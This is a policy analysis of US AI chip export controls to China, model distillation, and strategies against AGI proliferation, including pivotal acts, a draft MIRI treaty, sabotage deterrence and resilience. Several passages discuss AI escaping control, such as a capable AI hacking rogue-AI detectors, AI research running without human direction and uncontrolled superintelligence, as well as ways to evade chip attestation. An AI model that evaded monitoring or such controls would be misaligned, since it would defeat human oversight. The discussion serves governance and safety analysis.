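- David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American output.
- Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 per cent of the capacity its American competitors produce.

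Some of the spread probably comes from how each group treats foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Somala counts about 430,000 older Ascend chips in the 2026 total that use this stockpile or memory smuggled in 2025, and another 750,000 that use a slower type of memory. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. He expects the stockpile to run out this year.

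If Huawei then had only Chinese memory of this type, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, no more than 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. These counts also leave out software, which makes Nvidia's chips harder to replace. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia.

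By this measure, limits on chips could matter until at least 2030, eight years after they began. The H200 policy gave way after just over three years. Reuters reported on 19 November, in a story listed by CFR, that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee. At $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would come to about 80,000 chips. Washington had largely given way, and Beijing's reluctance and Nvidia's other customers were the main limits on deliveries.

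Huawei is weak partly because some controls have held. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Somala doubts that China will make its own before 2030. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that restrictions on chipmaking tools have slowed China significantly. The Dutch refusal to license extreme ultraviolet machines has outlasted several American chip rules, and China has not yet found a way to do without the machines.

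### The rival reading

Other analysts think that technology undermines the controls first and that politicians then loosen rules that no longer work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. In this view, the number of chips Huawei makes matters less than what Chinese developers can do with the chips they have.

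#### Cheaper training

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model threefold a year and China's compute stayed fixed, the delay formula used earlier would give the United States a lead of about 22 months. On that measure, the controls failed technically before they failed politically, because a Chinese developer could have matched a leading American model of October 2022 before the H200 policy was two years old, well before Trump abandoned it.

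The seven-to-one gap delays each new generation of models, so the control still has an effect after China matches an old one. But it can delay any one capability, such as AGI, by only 22 months, however long it stays in force.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs a critical mass of chips rather than parity. It notes that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 chips. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for dozens of such runs, although the paper expects the largest runs to need millions of chips by 2030.

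#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to find good ways of solving problems, and the copier only has to learn from the results. Chip controls do not account for this transfer. A Chinese company can collect the answers over the internet through an ordinary account, without owning or renting any controlled chips.

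Training a model on another model's outputs can take very little computing power. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere further trained an existing Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model on competition mathematics. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to improve several much smaller models.

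American AI companies say that Chinese rivals are using the output of American models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation has helped them. By the delay formula, a method that cut the compute a follower needs to a third would shorten the lead by a year, for example from 1.8 years to about ten months. That would matter more than most of the chip sales Congress is arguing about.

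Distillation has limits, though. The copier needs a capable base model, which takes a great deal of compute to train, and a stronger model to learn from. It will usually stay somewhat behind the leader, and it gets no help if the leader keeps its best model private. Distillation also does not supply the chips needed to run a model for millions of users. That fits AI Frontiers' conclusion that Chinese laboratories have produced highly competitive models despite the chip controls, but may find it harder to deploy them at scale.

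#### Loosening what no longer works

American limits on exporting encryption fit the view that control regimes fail technically first. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, but anyone could copy it once programmers had put it on the internet in the early 1990s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how knowledge spread through publications and open-source software while industry pressure grew, and how the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The authors see a close parallel with frontier AI.

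The chip controls fit this pattern less well. Supporters of Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China said that China was building its own chips anyway. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision helps Chinese companies make up for their compute shortage in the short term, which it could not do if the ban had stopped working. The reversals on the H20 and the Affiliates Rule had even less to do with technology, since Washington made both during trade talks with Beijing.

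Defenders of looser rules can also point to market share. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips now account for more than half of the country's AI chip market. But that share rises whenever Nvidia sells less, even if Chinese companies make no more chips.

### Goods, knowledge and the problem of few cases

The table sets the cases side by side.

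| Control | When members gave way | When the target could do without |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on Pakistan's nuclear programme | 1980 | 1987 |
| Nuclear suppliers' rules for India | 2008 | 1974 for a first explosion; still short of reactor fuel in 2008 |
| 2015 deal with Iran | 2018 | Iran was still keeping to the limits |
| US limits on encryption | By 2000 | Early 1990s |
| US ban on H200-class chips for China | December 2025 | About 2027 for one chip; after 2030 in volume |
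| Dutch refusal to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China | Still in force | Probably after 2030 |

Controls tended to fail politically first when they covered things that were physically hard to make, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips. Controls on encryption failed technically first because encryption was knowledge, which anyone could copy. Compute controls share features of both, because they restrict goods that are very hard to make in order to protect a lead in knowledge, and others can copy that knowledge through distillation without the goods. This may be why observers who count chips and observers who compare models reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

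Six cases are too few to support a rule, and they are not a fair sample, because historians write more about dramatic reversals than about a licensing office that refuses the same sale for twenty years. Dating the failures also takes judgement. Someone who thinks Pakistan was bound to succeed after 1976 would date the technical failure before the political one. Nobody can know what would have happened if Reagan had cut off aid, or if Trump had kept the H200 ban.

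Each kind of failure helps cause the other. When a target finds a way around a control, officials usually respond by restricting more goods. This produces the growing lists that Lind and Mastanduno describe, and allies that lose more sales with each expansion have more reason to defect. So a technical failure can lead to a political one years later.

Repeated American reversals also hasten technical failure by bringing forward the date when China can do without American chips. A government that expects the United States to reverse its controls will stockpile during gaps in the controls, as Chinese firms did with memory, and will pay for domestic factories before it needs them.

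The controls on high-bandwidth memory may soon offer a cleaner test than any of the cases in the table. They have been in force for two years, but the stockpile has softened their effect, so they should hurt Huawei most in 2027. If Washington trades them away that year while Chinese factories still make too little memory, the controls will clearly have failed politically first. If Washington keeps them and the factories exceed Somala's forecast of about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, the controls will have failed technically first.

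## How far to rely on rules and how far on technical means

Controls on scarce goods have tended to fail politically before they fail technically. This is an argument for building controls into the chip, which would leave politicians less to decide. Comparing how rules and technical means hold up under the same pressures gives some idea of how much that would help.

### Four instruments under five pressures

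The table assumes a strong version of each instrument. The statute bans chips above a threshold, with no waiver or expiry date. The allied agreement requires every member, including the United States, to get the others' consent before selling a listed product to China. The hardware check is a location check built into the firmware a chip needs to start up. The commercial incentive is faster licensing for buyers whose chips pass that check, plus priority for American buyers. The entries are judgements based on the cases described earlier.

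| Pressure | Statute | Allied agreement | Hardware check | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade bargain | Holds on paper, but a president can stop enforcing it | Holds unless the president openly breaks it | Cannot stop a sale that Washington permits | Weak |
| Lobbying | Holds until a later defence bill reopens it | Holds until a toolmaker wins over its own government | Weak while Nvidia alone signs the firmware | Strong in a shortage, weak in a glut |
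| Retaliation | Holds, at a rising price | Weak, because China can pick the most exposed member | Keeps working on chips already abroad | Does nothing for the industries China hits |
| An ally's defection | Holds only if US law reaches the ally's goods | Breaks, and others may follow | Still locates chips, but does not cover chipmaking machines | Helps if the ally values easier trade more than Chinese sales |
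| Cheaper training | Fails unless the limits tighten | Fails unless the lists change | Still locates chips, but each chip can do more | Fails |
| Sign that it is failing | BIS rules that a fast new chip is not meant for data centres | A member's toolmaker suddenly sells far more to China | Chips stop answering and nobody investigates | Chipmakers hold unsold stock |

A statutory ban is most useful to a president who wants to refuse a concession, because he can truthfully tell Beijing that only Congress could grant it. It is much less effective at stopping a president who wants to make the concession, as happened with the TikTok law.

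Chinese retaliation threatens an agreement more than a statute because China can choose which member to target. The Dutch government gave way within weeks in the Nexperia dispute, although the truce between Trump and Xi also contributed. A group of five countries can resist only as long as its most exposed member can, unless the others agree in advance to share the losses.

As training comes to need less compute, all four instruments fail as usually designed. Officials could lower a threshold on a schedule, but it would soon cover ordinary products. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, then to keep its effect the TPP limit of 4,800 would have to fall to 1,600 after one year and about 530 after two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's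 *Summary* (2026) puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which would give an ordinary PC a TPP of roughly 1,600 to 5,300. On that estimate, the limit would cover most home computers within a year. Cutting a country's total allowance of chips works better because officials can do it without restricting home computers.

Some of the warning signs are public. ASML's quarterly results showed the Chinese buying rush of 2023, and Nvidia's filings would show unsold stock. A lenient classification by BIS would stay hidden unless Congress required the agency to report it. For location checks, the number of chips that stop reporting is not very informative, since thousands may go offline each month for innocent reasons. A better measure would be the share of those chips that investigators have traced after, say, 60 days.

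If training comes to need less compute, the delay before other developers match the leader's models would shrink. By the formula used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should need about two years to match a given model if its compute is fixed and algorithms improve threefold a year. If such developers keep catching up in less than one year, the limits need rewriting, because either algorithms and the developers' own compute are together improving more than tenfold a year, or the developers are copying the leader's output.

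### What a hardware check still needs from people

Every technical mechanism described so far needs a government to mandate it, somebody to hold the keys, and somebody to act when it detects a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor what chips do, verify a claim about them, or enforce a limit. Monitoring and verification produce evidence, which is of little use unless somebody acts on it. Officials could have spotted the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures without any new technology.

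Enforcement mechanisms can act without an official's decision each time, so they are the best test of this finding. The strongest counterexample is a permanent, factory-set limit on chip-to-chip links, because nobody has to notice a violation. The limit does not bind later chips, but it can keep an earlier decision in force for the life of the chip. That is perhaps five years, longer than most recent American controls have lasted.

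Most other mechanisms help by changing what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a control lapses unless officials renew it every year, and in one year out of three they are too distracted or short of staff to do so. Its chance of lasting a four-year presidential term is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. If officials had to act to remove the control instead, the same neglect would leave it in place. A default does little against a president determined to sell, though 90-day licences would force him to approve the same chip about 16 times in a term.

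The evidence helps most when it reaches people outside the executive branch. Nvidia and BIS can both keep quiet about missing chips if only they see the records. Sharing those records with a committee of Congress and an allied government allows either to object and gives the next administration proof. Drafters should therefore choose who receives the results as carefully as they set the technical standard.

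In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that if inspectors do not know where the chips are, owners could probably circumvent attestation and similar tools by declining to update their firmware. They also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so it would remain even if new, monitored chips soon outnumbered the old ones.

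Rules and technical means cannot really substitute for each other. People who want to limit AGI proliferation disagree less about this than about how much time the two together can gain and how to use that time.

### Using AI to stop other AI projects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the most pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that weaker and weaker developers will be able to build AGI, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will also be able to. In his view, if all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

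He did not calculate his two-year figure, but it fits the delay formula. If compute is fixed and algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute is two years behind.

Yudkowsky concluded that the first people to build an aligned AGI, one that reliably does what they intend, would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. He called this a "pivotal act". Building only a weak, safe AI would not be enough, because someone else would build a stronger one. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", though he said he didn't advocate it and meant it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. He also argued that an AI that is safe only because it is weak could not stop all other projects.

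On this view, compute controls can last a few years at most, and they are useful because they reduce the number of projects running when the act takes place. Such an act would also remove the need for renewals, votes or allied consent, so it is the extreme case of relying on technical means. People in one laboratory would still have to authorise it and control the system.

The argument also depends on solving alignment first. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which lays out a similar case step by step, treats carrying out a pivotal act safely as a substantial difficulty in itself. Defenders reply that the idea is still not foolish. *Pivotal acts means something specific* dismisses general objections, such as the claim that single acts of heroism never make a big difference, on the grounds that AGI would be unlike anything in the past.

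Yudkowsky writes that a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the need for a pivotal act. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to bring about such a halt by restricting both chips and research. Its opening cites *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. MIRI, the institute most closely linked with pivotal acts, now puts its policy effort into an agreement between governments.

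### Many small steps instead of one act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that humanity needed a large change of course, but objected to one institution making it alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he described an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

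Critch thinks the process is safer because the changes come piece by piece, and easier because nobody sees one group preparing to change the world by force. A laboratory known to be planning to destroy its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into racing to act first. It would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder when those staff would turn on the company.

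Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI would be so complicated that a capable AI could probably hack it. These objections are serious for the example, but less serious for the general idea of dividing the work.

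Some options fall between rules and technical means. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers to watch AGI projects worldwide and intervene narrowly before anything dangerous happened. That would improve monitoring but would not settle who had the right to intervene in another country.

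Critch gives no figure for how long compute controls must last, but a process spread over many governments would need far more time than a single act. Allied chip controls are a fair small-scale test. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States each imposed part of the equipment controls, and all three sets of rules have been in force together for just over three years, but the gaps on servicing have lasted as long. Critch claimed that a process would be safer and more practical to attempt, not that it would succeed. Clear evidence that governments could not finish their parts in time would count against that claim, but by the time anyone was sure of it, it might be too late to try something else.

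### An international agreement with inspectors

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop work on superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe, which they think could take decades. The main limits apply to training, measured in FLOP, the number of calculations a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement would prohibit a run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would need approval and monitoring.
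- Further training of an existing model could not use more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

These limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s at peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The November 2026 American rule on rented computing, by contrast, applies from roughly 760 H100s in a data centre, and a customer just under that line could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. Real training runs below peak speed, so it would take longer in both cases, but the ratio between the two times would be the same.

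The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial part. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the prohibited level. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a legal training run could produce a similar model in about 15 months. A major invention could shorten that without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

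China and the United States would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, with other countries joining later. Inspectors from both would have to approve a monitored training run, and either country could demand an inspection at short notice. Penalties would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, include narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

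That clause requires the most from a country when it has the least reason to cooperate. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, and a president who decided to leave this agreement would be very unlikely to hand over American chips first. Requiring both governments' consent keeps either one from quietly loosening the limits, but it also lets either one block an inspection or a budget.

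The draft accepts that the political will does not exist yet. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably give a couple of years. It expresses hope that a crisis or a better understanding of the risks will change governments' minds, and it proposes a staged start, beginning with domestic chip tracking and a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. The restrictions would end after years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse. The draft also says that the plan could fail if developers found a way to build superintelligence with little compute.

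The main 2026 alternative, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), also called Plan A, would slow development without stopping it. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building better models slowly under a "verified slowdown", and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except the models' weights (Axios' *First look* (2026)). In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he called Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

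Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 response, describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that gives both countries time to check their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners. In that account, transparency is attractive because people could find out what is frightening and stop doing it.

Ten years is more than three times as long as the H200 policy lasted. A threefold yearly improvement compounds to about 59,000-fold over ten years, so no fixed limit on compute could produce the delay by itself. Publishing research would make the delay harder to achieve, because every developer would have the best methods and only the shortage of chips would hold back the weaker ones. But inspectors would also know which methods existed and could adjust the limits before a low-compute method spread.

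Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are slightly more hopeful in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so. If they are wrong about China, an agreement is much less likely.

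### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, by cyberattack or by striking a data centre. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no rival could trust a promise not to. They think the most likely route to such control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human direction. The data centres involved are large, hot and hard to bury, and their supply chains are fragile, so states can threaten them. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss which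 activities would provoke an attack, and avoid fortifying their data centres. They expect the standoff to last "for some years", until states replace it with verification.

This position relies less on export controls than the others do, because a data centre with a million smuggled chips is still a visible target, whoever sold them. The position fails if training comes to need so little computing power that a dangerous project fits in an ordinary building, or if so many states can build AGI that nobody can watch them all.

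#### Whether a threat of sabotage deters

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why nuclear deterrence does not carry over to an AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can respond. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, both invented values, a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 12. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting more attractive.

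The model's AGI race has no equivalent of those surviving weapons, because the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner fails at alignment, the loser suffers the disaster too, so waiting does not make a competitor safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on attacking the project early, not on retaliating afterwards. The same formula can represent this if *π* becomes the chance that a project survives sabotage, and it gives some support to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They point out that a sabotaged state loses its programme, but it would lose roughly the same by stopping. If there is no further damage, *D* is zero and the formula becomes *I* ÷ *π*. Cutting a project's chance of success from 90 to 30 per cent then raises the prize needed to justify racing only from 1.1 to 3.3 times the cost, so a government that believed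 the prize was world dominance would still race.

Defenders of the threat reply that it is useful even when it doesn't stop the race. It forces the racer to spend money on fortifications, steers the racer away from the riskiest methods, and shows everyone else the racer's intentions. That seems right, but the benefit is much smaller than that of preventing the project.

#### Seeing the project in time

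Deterrence also depends on knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are unreliable, so both sides may think they are ahead and go to war believing they can win.

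Location checks and chip registers are useful beyond export control because chips are easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. A government that knows roughly how many chips its rival has, and where they are, is less likely to attack out of panic.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubted the whole scheme, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could open such a lead quickly. They say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. One critic, David Abecassis of MIRI, thinks it could take days or weeks. Evidence for his estimate would force Hendrycks and Khoja to draw the line earlier, and evidence that superintelligence would give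 no decisive advantage would remove the reason for sabotage.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread whatever governments do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) as the main defence against catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

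They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. They write that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because the core techniques are well known, and that open models and paid access to the best ones keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but one that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

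Critics of nonproliferation argue that enforcing it properly would require governments to license open models, restrict paid access and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. These restrictions would burden companies that had done no harm, and officials would keep asking for more as AI improved. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could make the controls ineffective anyway, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

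Resilience would take many smaller measures. In cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. They note that freely available tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that defenders also benefited from them, after a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

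Resilience measures, such as updating a hospital's software, avoid the first pressure in the table because Beijing cannot seek concessions on them in a trade deal. But resilience has a political weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and local bodies have to do the work, while an export ban takes one decision by the executive. A resilience programme that depends on a yearly budget can also end as quietly as an export control.

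The 22-month lead implied by the compute gap between the United States and China is the time a Chinese developer would need to train the same model with its own methods and chips. The estimate of "a few months" is lower because it includes what developers gain from published methods and from copying stronger models' answers. The shorter estimate is the better guide for capabilities that companies sell to the public, and MIRI's six months for an American pause is close to it. A company that kept its most advanced model private would give followers much less to copy, so compute controls could delay AGI itself for longer.

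Critics mostly dispute the assumption that defenders can keep up. Scher and colleagues expect at least one AI-assisted technology, possibly biological weapons, to favour attackers so strongly that defence is infeasible. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a period in which to act before important systems are secured. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), partly agrees with both sides. He expects today's frontier risks to reach open models on home computers, but thinks many people would find the most likely government responses almost as appalling as the risks themselves. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs, but that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology.

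Resilience also doesn't reduce the number of AGI developers. It helps against criminals using a powerful model, but better hospital software would not protect much against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that they do not expect one soon. They have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, so they should reconsider if those predictions clearly fail. Their own test also makes precautionary limits easier to justify when there is evidence of harm and no less restrictive alternative would work.
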